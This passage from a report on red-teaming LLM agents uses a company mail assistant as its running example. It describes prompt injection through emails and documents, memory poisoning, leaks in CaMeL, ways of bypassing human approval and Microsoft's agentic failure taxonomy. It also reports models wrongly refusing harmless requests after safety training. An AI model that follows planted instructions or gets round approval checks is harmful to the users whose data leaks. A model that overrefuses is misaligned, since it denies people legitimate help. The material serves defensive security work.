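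*RADE* treats a change in D as a reason to inspect the affected requests, since the new outcomes may be better. D also misses changes within an outcome type. For example, it stays at zero if the assistant still sends an email but now attaches the wrong file. If the stored requests are all ordinary, a D of zero doesn't show whether the assistant's response to attacks has changed.

### Changes to prompts, safeguards and tools

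The system's owner can invalidate a test result without changing the model. Suppose employees complain that the assistant is slow, and the company reduces how much the model reasons before it answers. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning levels, partly because they have more opportunity to notice a hostile framing. The faster assistant could therefore be easier to attack, even though its model and prompt are the same.

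Moving a model to another host can remove a safeguard. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API doesn't apply that filter. A one-line edit to the system prompt can also create a weakness. If the company adds an instruction to act promptly on requests from senior managers, an attacker has a new reason to pose as one.

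A new tool can change both how an attacker gets in and what he can do afterwards. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats tools, retrieved documents, memory, cloud credentials and communication with other agents as separate points of attack. Suppose the company gives Release A a memory for notes on each employee's preferences. A hostile email that fails to get any data sent out might still plant a note that influences the assistant a week later. The original test could not have caught this, because it counted an attack as successful only when company data appeared in the outgoing mail log.

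A tool can also change without changing its name when its maker ships an update. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the update channel as a place where an attacker who has compromised a supplier can maintain long-term access to the system. A new permission can make a successful attack more harmful without making any attack more likely to succeed. If the assistant gains access to the payroll folder, the old success rate may still be accurate, but a successful attack could now expose payroll data.

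### Changes in the documents and the number of users

Some changes don't alter the configuration file. Employees edit the company's shared documents every day, and Release A reads whatever its search returns. Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that a few planted documents can steer a system's answers on a chosen subject. A test on Monday's documents provides no evidence about an instruction that someone plants on Tuesday. If the company gives a contractor editing rights to a project folder, everyone at the contractor's firm may be able to plant one.

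Risk grows with the size of the deployment, even if neither the assistant nor its attackers change. Suppose one hostile email in 10,000 succeeds, a rate that the 300 clean attempts could not have ruled out. The company should expect one success every 500 days in a pilot that receives 20 hostile emails a day, but one every five days after a company-wide rollout that receives 2,000 a day. A remaining risk that was acceptable for the pilot may no longer be acceptable after the rollout. A larger deployment also gives attackers more to steal, so they may put in more effort than the testers did.

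### What attackers learn

In January 2025, a team at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much a test result can change when only the attacks change. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the team's tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for prompt injection against a system that can take actions.

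The team used AgentDojo, a public test framework with four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent encounters data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The new Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against the attacks that came with the framework. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest original attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the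 setting an agent works in.

Both tests used the same model and framework. Anyone who had compared the two Sonnet versions using the original attacks would have correctly concluded that the newer one was an improvement, but would have greatly overestimated its resistance to a determined attacker. The study covered one model in simulated settings, and its figures are weak evidence about current models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, because attackers can study whatever system they are targeting.

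CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success. Across five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Some tasks remained hard however often the attacker tried, so the average stayed below the near-certain success that the repeated-attempt formula would have predicted. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately.

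In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The original tests of most of these defences found near-zero attack success, but against the adaptive attackers most failed more than 90% of the time.

An attacker can also reuse attacks that others developed against a different system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though the number of successes differed sharply between models. Some types of attack worked across many models and scenarios, and attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones.

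CAISI's result is compatible with the low transfer between Gemma generations, because the Gemma figures are rates over all the successful attacks in the study, while CAISI was describing certain families that stood out. The typical attack may fail on another model even though a few work widely, and attackers will pass those few around. The mail assistant can therefore become easier to attack when someone publishes a method that worked on a competitor's product.

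### Properties that design enforces

The best objection to the snapshot argument is that some security properties don't depend on how the model behaves. If the mail assistant had no permission to send email, no hostile message could get it to send one. Neither a new model nor a new attack would change that, so the company could keep relying on this conclusion without repeating the test.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) generalizes the idea. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. This limits what the agent can do, but according to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

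CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to keep more of the usefulness. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two language models. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the latest budget summary in her mail and send it to Ben. The steps would be as follows:

1. A privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program: search the mail, extract the summary, send it to Ben.
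2. A quarantined model reads the mail and extracts the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the summary under a label that records where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the text itself.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. A policy might forbid sending a private document to anyone outside its list of permitted readers.

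If one of the emails says to send the salary file to an outside address, the plan doesn't change, because the program contains no step for doing so and the instruction never reaches the model that could add one. The attacker might still corrupt the data that the plan uses, for instance by getting the quarantined model to extract the wrong address for Ben. The labels and policies are meant to stop that kind of attack.

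This is stronger evidence about the plan than any number of failed attacks. The email's wording can't affect the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. But the guarantee depends on assumptions that changes to the system can break.

The first assumption is that the employee's request is trustworthy. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among CaMeL's limitations, along with its reliance on correct policies. If she pastes an attacker's email into her request, the attacker's words go straight to the planning model. A combination of permitted steps can also cause harm. For example, one policy might allow the assistant to copy a document into a project folder, and another might allow it to share that folder with a supplier, who could then read the document.

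The interpreter must also track every route by which information can travel. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's implementation does not. It marks a variable as secret if the program changes it after checking secret data. But if the program changes the variable only when an account balance is low, leaving it unchanged reveals that the balance is not low, yet the variable keeps its public label. They found another leak in the software around the interpreter, which can retry a blocked plan repeatedly and reveal a little about the secret each time. These flaws were in the original design, so a company that assumed complete protection would have been wrong from the start.

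A change to the system's structure can void the guarantee even if every part still works as intended. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent could call one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then included it in a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

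On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. Protecting the agents separately lost the guarantee, though, and an attacker who understood the system's structure could get around the protection. A company that looked only at the 0.2% figure might wrongly conclude that the protection still held with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues restored the separation by sending untrusted data between agents through its own channel, and measured no successful attacks. They ran these experiments without any data policies, and a rule against emailing outside addresses would have stopped this particular leak.

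Pressure to make a product more useful can also undo a guarantee. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company whose employees complain about blocked requests might loosen the policies or switch them off, which would leave the plan protected but not the data. Maintaining the policies is another problem. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, expect policies to become inconsistent in organisations with hundreds of tools, because each tool has its own.

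| Property | What it assumes | A change that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send company data outside | It has no tool that reaches the outside world | Adding web browsing, since a web request can carry data |
| Search returns only files the employee may read | The access settings on every file are correct | Someone moves the salary file into a folder open to all staff |
| Planted text can't add steps to a plan | The planning model sees only trusted text | Another agent passes on what it has read |
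| Private data goes only to permitted readers | The policies are correct and the tracking is complete | Switching off the checks, or adding a tool without a policy |

The objection therefore limits the snapshot argument but doesn't refute it. Where the design enforces a property, the company can ignore new attack wording, and often a new model too. It still has to check that the assumptions hold, but it can do much of that by reading configurations and access lists, which takes less work than attacking the system and is more conclusive. Release A currently benefits little from this, because it can read everything the employee can and send mail anywhere without approval.

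Even a redesigned assistant would still face threats that no such guarantee covers. An employee who wants a fraudulent message needs the assistant only to draft text, which is its job. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL controls tool calls but doesn't inspect the final answer, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to the reader, who might follow it. For both threats, the evidence still comes from tests of how one version of the model behaved.

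## How findings change the threat list

Suppose the company does give the mail assistant a memory for notes on employees' preferences. Before shipping this version, the testers hide an instruction in a shared document. They ask a question that leads the assistant to retrieve the document, and it answers correctly but also saves the instruction as a note. In a later session, they ask it to reply to a supplier, and it sends a copy of the reply to an outside address.

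Release A's threat list has an entry for hidden instructions in documents, but the entry describes the harm as happening when the assistant reads the file. A tester following it would stop after the first session and record a failed attack. If the team repairs the memory but doesn't update the list, whoever plans the next cycle could make the same mistake. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) notes a similar gap in research, where studies of how well agents use tools typically don't connect their findings to a risk taxonomy (an organised list of kinds of risk).

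### What a threat entry contains

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks on Microsoft's products in a standard form that is a good base for a threat entry. It covers the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident. The methods consist of tactics (the stages of the attack), techniques (how the attacker completes each stage) and a procedure (the exact steps for reproducing the attack).

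In one example, a scammer emails hidden instructions to an assistant that summarises mail. The weakness is that the model has difficulty telling instructions from data. The assistant outputs a malicious link, and the impact depends on what happens when the user clicks it. An attack may exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness may need several mitigations, so a team shouldn't assume that one fix resolves an entry on the threat list.

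This form describes an attack. A threat entry also has to tell the team what to do about it, so it needs a few more fields. The new entry for the mail assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can edit a shared document, including contractors |
| Entry point | A document that the assistant retrieves to answer a question |
| Asset | Company data that the employee can read |
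| Preconditions | Memory is on; the assistant can save notes and send mail to any address without approval |
| Consequence | The assistant copies correspondence to an outsider in later sessions, until someone deletes the note |
| Evidence | 6 successes in 40 planned trials; build number, dates and logs |
| Defence | None yet; proposed: the employee approves each new note |
| Linked tests | Planted document followed by a second session; harmless preference that the assistant should remember |
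| Owner | The engineer responsible for the memory feature |
| Review date | In three months, or sooner if the memory, the system prompt or the permission to send mail changes |

The preconditions help most when the system changes. If the company later blocks mail to unknown addresses, the owner can see that the recorded attack should no longer work and rerun the linked tests to check. Without the preconditions field, someone would have to work out from old logs which parts of the system the attack depended on.

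*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests mapping each finding to a threat category and an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. Here, the invariant could be that text from a document never becomes a standing instruction. Testers can then look for other ways to violate it. The same work sorts responses into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. Switching the memory off for a week would be an immediate mitigation, and requiring approval for each note would be a structural change. If the company ships without either, it has accepted the risk, and the entry should name who decided this.

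### From one transcript to a class of attack

Several explanations could fit what the assistant did in the transcript. It may have obeyed one peculiar phrase, or it may save any instruction it reads. The testers can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. They rerun the attack with the memory off, then with the instruction in an email instead of a document, then with different wording. They can also write the note into the memory themselves to see whether the assistant obeys it regardless of how it got there.

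*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2025 white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team, shows why the cause matters more than the first success rate. The team built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could reply to a message, ignore it or notify the user, and that decided for itself what to memorise. They sent it one poisoned email, then 30 ordinary ones, 10 for each type of action. The 10 that needed a reply all concerned internal code, the subject the attacker wanted to read about. The attack succeeded 4 times out of 10.

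In the other six cases, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage it to check first, the success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its user would have had little reason to notice anything wrong.

A test with 10 relevant emails can't measure a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 is about 12% to 74%. But the explanation for the failures is useful even with so few emails. A team that recorded only "40%" might approve a prompt edit that makes the assistant more attentive to its notes, without realising that the edit could double the attacker's chance of success.

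Suppose the instruction to the company's assistant also works when it arrives by email and when it is worded in several different ways. The team can now say that the cause is that the assistant saves instructions from text the employee didn't write and later treats them as the employee's own. The class of attack then covers any route by which an outsider's text can reach the assistant's memory. If the company connects the assistant to a calendar, the class will immediately include meeting invitations.

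*AgentDoG* (2026) separates the source of a risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm, which here are the planted text, the unchecked write to memory and the leaked correspondence. Recording them separately makes it easier to see that another source could trigger the same failure, or that the same failure could cause a different harm. For instance, a planted note could make the assistant recommend a dishonest supplier without leaking anything.

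Testers can also start with the possible impacts and then look for ways an attacker could cause them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend this because it is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks.

The cause testers identify is usually a flaw in the system, such as a missing check or an excessive permission, and they can seldom explain why the attack worked on the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that when a prompt elicits harmful content, they have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would. The team should therefore define the class by components it can inspect, and extend it only to cases where variants have worked. If the instruction had failed in every email, the entry should have covered only documents.

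### Six kinds of edit

A finding can change the list in several ways besides adding an entry.

| Edit | When the team makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | No entry has the right preconditions, defence or tests | Instructions that persist in memory |
| Split | One entry covers attacks that need different defences | Separate documents that only staff can edit from those that outsiders can edit |
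| Merge | Two entries have the same cause, defence and tests | Combine hidden text in comments with hidden text in footnotes |
| Re-rank | An attack has become more or less likely, or its harm has changed | Move the document entry up after contractors get editing rights |
| Correct | A field is wrong | The entry says employees see every reply before it goes out, but the logs show that they don't |
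| Retire | A precondition no longer exists | The company removes the memory feature |

The memory attack is better as a separate entry than as part of the existing document entry, because removing the poisoned document stops the original attack but leaves the note in memory. The tests also differ, since only the memory attack needs a second session. But a team that adds an entry for every successful wording will soon have a list too long to maintain, and most of its entries will result from the same missing check.

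A series of failed attacks is a better reason to lower an entry's rank than to retire it. A test can miss an attack that works every time, as happened in the 300 failed attempts on Release A. Retiring the entry is more appropriate if the team can also show that something the attack depends on is no longer present.

### Updating an estimated success rate

The team ranks entries partly by how often the attack is likely to work, and it may need an estimate before it has much evidence. Suppose it expects the memory attack to succeed about 5% of the time, because the company has retrained the model to ignore planted instructions. It can express this guess as a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate p is:

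plausibility of p ∝ p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), with mean a ÷ (a + b)

The team chooses Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 1/20, or 5%. This gives the guess about as much weight as 20 earlier trials with one success. Each new success then adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. The planned test produces 6 successes and 34 failures:

Beta(1 + 6, 19 + 34) = Beta(7, 53)

The new mean is 7/60, or 11.7%. It is closer to the observed rate of 15% than to the original guess of 5% because the 40 trials outweigh the 20 imaginary ones. The estimate is still rough, as 95% of the new distribution lies between about 5% and 21%.

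The result also depends on how confident the team was in its starting guess. If it had started from Beta(5, 95), which also has a mean of 5% but counts as 100 earlier trials, the same test would have given an estimate of only 7.9%. The entry should include the starting guess as well as the number of successes and failures. The testers should also exclude the transcript that first revealed the attack. They are investigating the attack because that attempt succeeded, so counting it as an ordinary trial would inflate the estimate.

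The 11.7% doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. An instruction in an email might leak one document, whereas a note saved in memory might leak correspondence for months before anyone finds the note. If the team multiplied both success rates by the harm from one leaked message, it would rank the memory attack far too low.

Like any success rate, it also leaves out the variety of the trials and the skill of the attacker.

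A single rate also doesn't show how often each stage of the attack succeeds. Suppose the assistant saved the instruction in 12 of the 40 trials and acted on it in 6 of those 12. The overall rate is 30% × 50% = 15%. If a later prompt edit makes the assistant consult its notes every time, as in Microsoft's experiment, the 50% could rise to 100%. The attack would then succeed 30% of the time without the attacker changing anything.

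After a change like that, the old estimate should carry less weight. The team could halve both parameters to Beta(3.5, 26.5), which keeps the mean at 11.7% but lets new results shift it more. The team has to judge how far to discount the old trials, based on how much the change matters.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Microsoft has revised a much larger list in public. In April 2025 its AI red team published the first version of its failure taxonomy for agentic systems, which pursue goals by observing their surroundings and taking actions. Bryan and colleagues listed 27 failure modes and sorted them in two ways. The first separates security failures, which damage the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society. The second separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agentic systems, from "existing" failures, which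 also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. One agent impersonating another is an example of a novel failure.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which announced version 2.0 in June 2026, describes the first version as "largely forward-looking". Many entries in the first version were predictions about systems that few people had yet deployed, although Microsoft says it also drew on red teaming of the company's own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers.

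Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. One is that open-source agent frameworks spread faster than security teams were ready for. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, received over 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. An audit shortly after launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and in the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and credentials. OpenClaw's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

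The second reason is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which became the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 2025 security researchers and vendors published 99 catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software. Attackers also began to exploit poisoned tool descriptions, previously a theoretical risk. The third reason is that agents that operate a screen by looking at it and clicking moved from research into products. The fourth is a year of red teaming against deployed agents.

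Only the last of these comes from Microsoft's own findings. A team that updated its list only from its own test results would have missed the other three until its product used the new technology and a tester thought to attack it.

Version 2.0 added seven categories:

| Added category | What happens | Relation to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party plugin, tool or prompt template contains natural-language instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Microsoft calls it a novel failure |
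| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Separates the attacker's objective from the broader "agent compromise" |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions, and the coordinating agent believes it | Close to "agent impersonation", which involved adding a malicious agent |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Text or images on a screen contain instructions that a person would not notice | No meaningful precedent |
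| Session context contamination | Data introduced early in a session biases later steps without triggering a safeguard | Resembles memory poisoning, but works within one session |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits tool descriptions or the trust between connected servers | Updates "function compromise", which predated the standard |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | Leaked prompts were mostly an embarrassment in simple chat, but help an attacker plan against an agent |

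In the terms used for the mail assistant, visual attacks are clearly an addition, while goal hijacking resembles a split. The disclosure category is partly a re-ranking, because prompt leaks were already a familiar problem but the damage an attacker could do with the information had changed.

### Which predictions held up

In Microsoft's year of testing, testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. They wore users down with requests, manipulated the model's decision about whether to ask for approval, or split a harmful act into steps, none of which clearly needed review. In several engagements, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action after someone had started the agent.

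Prompt injection through outside content remained the most reliable way in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. Session contamination and gradual escalation were also highly effective, and they were hard to detect because no single step looked unusual. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the system worked, which testers could often do by asking it.

Microsoft says that the engagements confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't identify them in its announcement. Readers can infer some of them from the findings. In 2025 Bryan and colleagues called prompt injection through outside content potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and the later tests support this assessment. They also predicted that memory would become a more important target and that bypassing human approval would do more harm once agents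 asked for it less often. Both failures turned up frequently in the tests.

The taxonomy classed all three as "existing." The failures that its first version classed as novel included inserting a malicious agent and poisoning the process that creates new agents. The announced findings don't mention results for either. The testers may have met few systems that allow such attacks, or may not have tried them, so the lack of reported results isn't evidence that those predictions were wrong.

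The announcement describes seven threats added to the list and none removed, though knowing which predictions failed would help other companies decide what to test less. It also gives frequencies only in words, such as "very high", without the number of engagements or attempts. A company can use it to choose what to test, but would have to guess to turn it into a starting estimate like Beta(1, 19).

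The findings suggest a correction to the mail assistant's new entry, which proposes employee approval of each note as the defence. If the model decides which notes need approval, planted text might stop it from requesting approval. Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when an agent must seek approval, and approval messages built from the actual tool call instead of the agent's own description. The defence field should specify both. Otherwise, the employee might approve a note that the assistant wrongly describes as a formatting preference.

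### How public lists record changes

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It grew out of a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations compiled in 2020. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes version 5.0.0, which had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. This version added entries for poisoning an agent's memory and its conversation thread. Microsoft links memory poisoning in its own taxonomy to ATLAS entry AML.T0080. The company could put that number in its new entry too, so that its testers would know where to look for related cases and mitigations.

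Version 5.0.0 also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. According to MITRE's *secure ai v2 release* (2026), users can now filter the matrix by these grades, and new submission procedures make it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

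OWASP's Top 10 ranks a small number of broad risks and bases most of the ranking on practitioners' votes. A new attack can enter ATLAS with a "feasible" grade, which shows that the evidence is thin, but it can enter the Top 10 only by replacing another risk. OWASP's separate Agentic Security Initiative has more detailed guidance on threats to agents. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* describes this guidance as a reference based on threat models.

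ATLAS is therefore more useful for finding candidate entries, and the Top 10 is more useful for persuading managers to fund tests. Neither can rank the threats to a particular system. A "realized" technique has worked against someone, but if it needs memory and the company's assistant has none, it should go at the bottom of the list or be left off.

Public lists also need rules for removing entries. MITRE has explicit rules for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) distinguishes revoked entries, which MITRE has replaced with another entry, from deprecated ones, which it has withdrawn without a replacement. Deleted entries no longer appear in the data.

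MITRE keeps a record of deprecated techniques and can restore them. The October edition of its *Updates* (2026) reports the return of a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that had last appeared in version 11 of ATT&CK, which had by then reached version 20. The company should keep its retired entries for the same reason. If it removes the memory feature and reintroduces it two years later, testers can use the old entry instead of rediscovering the attack.

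### Design assumptions that go out of date

A threat list depends on assumptions about the design, so it can become wrong even if no new attack appears. Suppose the design document for the memory feature says that notes contain only preferences the employee has stated, so the team ranks memory attacks low. Later, a product manager asks for the assistant to also remember useful facts from documents, and nobody tells the testers.

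Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes Clarity, an open-source tool for keeping track of such assumptions. It takes engineers through a structured conversation about the problem they want to solve, possible solutions and what could go wrong. Several AI reviewers separately examine the plan from angles such as security and human error, and the team then groups the failures and decides how to handle them. Clarity saves the results as plain text files beside the project's code, so engineers can review changes to them as they would changes to the code.

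Clarity records which files depend on which others, so when someone changes the problem statement, it prompts the team to reconsider the solution and the failure analysis. It also records important decisions, with the criteria, the options and the reasons for the choice. Six months later, an engineer could find out why the assistant was allowed to save notes without approval and check whether that reason still holds.

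In the example, Clarity would help if the product manager edited the statement about what notes contain. Microsoft describes the tool as responding to changes in documents, so it could miss an outdated failure analysis if only the code changed. Microsoft argues for the tool by saying that the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough. That is plausible from a team that has tested so many products, but the announcement has no data on whether teams using Clarity make fewer such mistakes.

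### Lists that record what testers like to find

Testers tend to look where they have succeeded before. If the company's testers are good at writing hostile emails, they will produce findings about email, which raise email's rank on the threat list and justify more email tests. The list can then reflect the testers' skills more than the actual threats. Rewarding testers for the number of findings would strengthen this habit.

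Testers can check the threat list against attacks in the field. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* cites figures from Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, which cover 90 days of activity on AI systems hosted on Azure. Malicious links inserted through the output of models and tools made up 52% of the observed attack activity. Attempts to bypass safety measures, including jailbreaks, made up 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%.

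This looks quite different from the red team's findings, in which the bypass of human approval came first, but the two sets of data measure different things. The field data covers activity that Microsoft's monitoring recognised, whether or not it did any harm, while the red team reports what skilled testers could achieve. Attackers may have little need to defeat approval steps while planting links is easy, or they may be defeating them in ways that the monitoring doesn't recognise.

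Even so, the comparison shows that the mail assistant's list is missing an attack. The list covers company data going out and employees seeking forbidden help, but not an outsider's email that gets the assistant to put a malicious link in a summary. Bullwinkel and colleagues use almost exactly that attack as their example. An employee may trust the link more because it comes from the company's own assistant. The team should add this attack to the list without waiting for its own testers to find the problem.

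A coverage matrix helps to reveal such gaps earlier. It lists the kinds of failure in one direction and the entry points in the other, and each cell records what the team has tested. Part of the matrix for the version with memory could look like this:

| Failure | Incoming mail | Shared documents | Employee's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data goes outside in the same session | 0 of 300, before the memory was added | Not tested | Not tested |
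| Instruction persists in memory | A few variants worked; no planned trials | 6 of 40 | Not tested |
| Summary contains a malicious link | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assistant reveals its tools or approval rules | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hidden instructions on a screen | Does not apply: the assistant can't operate a screen | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Microsoft advises teams to add its seven new categories to their matrices. For each category, they should ask whether the failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. A cell marked "does not apply" should include the reason, so that someone can reopen it when the reason no longer holds. The last row would need tests as soon as the assistant could use a web browser visually.

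The matrix shows that a 31st test with a hostile email would add less than a first test of malicious links. It shows how good the existing tests are only if each cell also gives the number of distinct attacks. Some empty cells are more urgent than others, so a team that fills them from left to right may spend weeks on minor harms.

The rows also cover only failures that someone has already named. A company that built its matrix from Microsoft's first taxonomy in 2025 would have had no row for capability disclosure, which later proved to be the first step in many of the most damaging attacks. Testers therefore need time to attack the system without the matrix, and any failure they find that doesn't fit an existing row needs a new one.

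## Attack, repair and retest before a release

The mail assistant's coverage matrix had an empty cell for malicious links in summaries. Suppose the testers now fill it by writing 40 different emails, each with hidden instructions to put an attacker's link in the summary, and sending each one once. The link appears in 24 of the 40 summaries. The company wants to ship this version in a month, so it has time for a few rounds of repair and retesting.

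### One round on the mail assistant

First, an engineer who didn't write the attacks reproduces them on the same build. She resends the successful emails several times and shortens each one to see which part the assistant responds to. If she skips this, the team may spend a week repairing something unrelated to the failure.

The team then ranks the link attack against its other open findings. Anyone who can send an email can try it, it works more than half the time, and one click could give the attacker an employee's password. The memory attack could do more lasting harm, but the company can avoid it for now by shipping with the memory switched off, so the team can spend the month on the link attack.

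The engineers could repair the model or the surrounding system. They could train the model on hostile emails paired with correct summaries, so that the assistant learns to ignore planted instructions. Or they could add software that removes every link from a summary. This would work however the attacker words the email, but employees who want a link would have to open the original message. The product manager prefers training, and the team tries that first.

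Before the retraining starts, the testers write 40 more emails and keep them from the engineers. These are the held-out attacks. They use disguises that appear nowhere in the training set, because a paraphrase of a known attack would be too easy a test. The testers also collect 100 ordinary tasks. They run everything before and after the repair:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that succeed | 24 of 40 (60%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
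| Held-out attacks that succeed | 22 of 40 (55%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly refused | 2 of 100 | 7 of 100 |

The repair cut the success rate of the known attacks by 96% and that of the held-out attacks by 59%, so the team would have overestimated the repair if it had rerun only the known attacks. The two sets worked about equally often before the repair, so the held-out emails aren't just harder to resist. More likely, the model has learned partly to ignore planted instructions and partly to recognise the disguises it trained on.

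Attackers will use their own disguises, so 22.5% is the better guide to what happens after release. Because the test used only 40 emails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 38%. Even at 11%, an attacker who sends ten different emails has about a 69% chance of getting at least one link through, if the attempts are independent.

The rise in refusals is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 2 against 7 about one time in six. But the testers can also read the refusals. If five of them are for requests such as "summarise this invitation and include the registration link", the model has evidently started treating links in general as suspicious. That pattern is stronger evidence of the problem than the count.

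The company needs another round, and adjusting the model's overall caution won't be enough. A more cautious model would stop some of the nine remaining attacks but refuse more invitations, and a less cautious one would do the reverse. The engineers could instead train the model on pairs of similar emails, one with a planted link and one with a genuine link, so that it learns the difference. Or they could stop relying on the model for this threat and use software to remove links.

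Either way, the testers need new held-out attacks for round two. Once the engineers have studied the nine that worked, those attacks are no longer held out, and a good result on them would mean no more than the drop from 24 to 1 did in round one.

### Training away what the red team finds

Microsoft used the name "break-fix cycle" for its work on the Phi-3 models, a family of language models small enough that one could run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a round with five stages:

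1. Engineers assembled safety training data from public datasets and wrote more in response to the red team's findings.
2. They trained the model on this data, mixed with other training data.
3. They ran safety and quality benchmarks on the resulting versions and chose release candidates.
4. A separate red team attacked the candidates.
5. The benchmark and red-team results showed which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

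The red team imitated users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried to get it with public jailbreaks, simple encodings or gradually escalating conversations. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and the testers checked the scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of prompts the red team had used. This is good evidence that the models improved on those prompts, but the red team's findings had also shaped the training data, and Haider and colleagues don't report a separate result for held-out attacks. The 75% is therefore more comparable to the mail assistant's drop from 24 to 1 than to its drop from 22 to 9. Haider and colleagues also say that repeated rounds fixed many more risks than a single training run typically can, but they don't give single-run results for comparison.

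They did measure wrongful refusals on the finished models, using a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), for comparison | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, for comparison | 4.0% | 0.8% |

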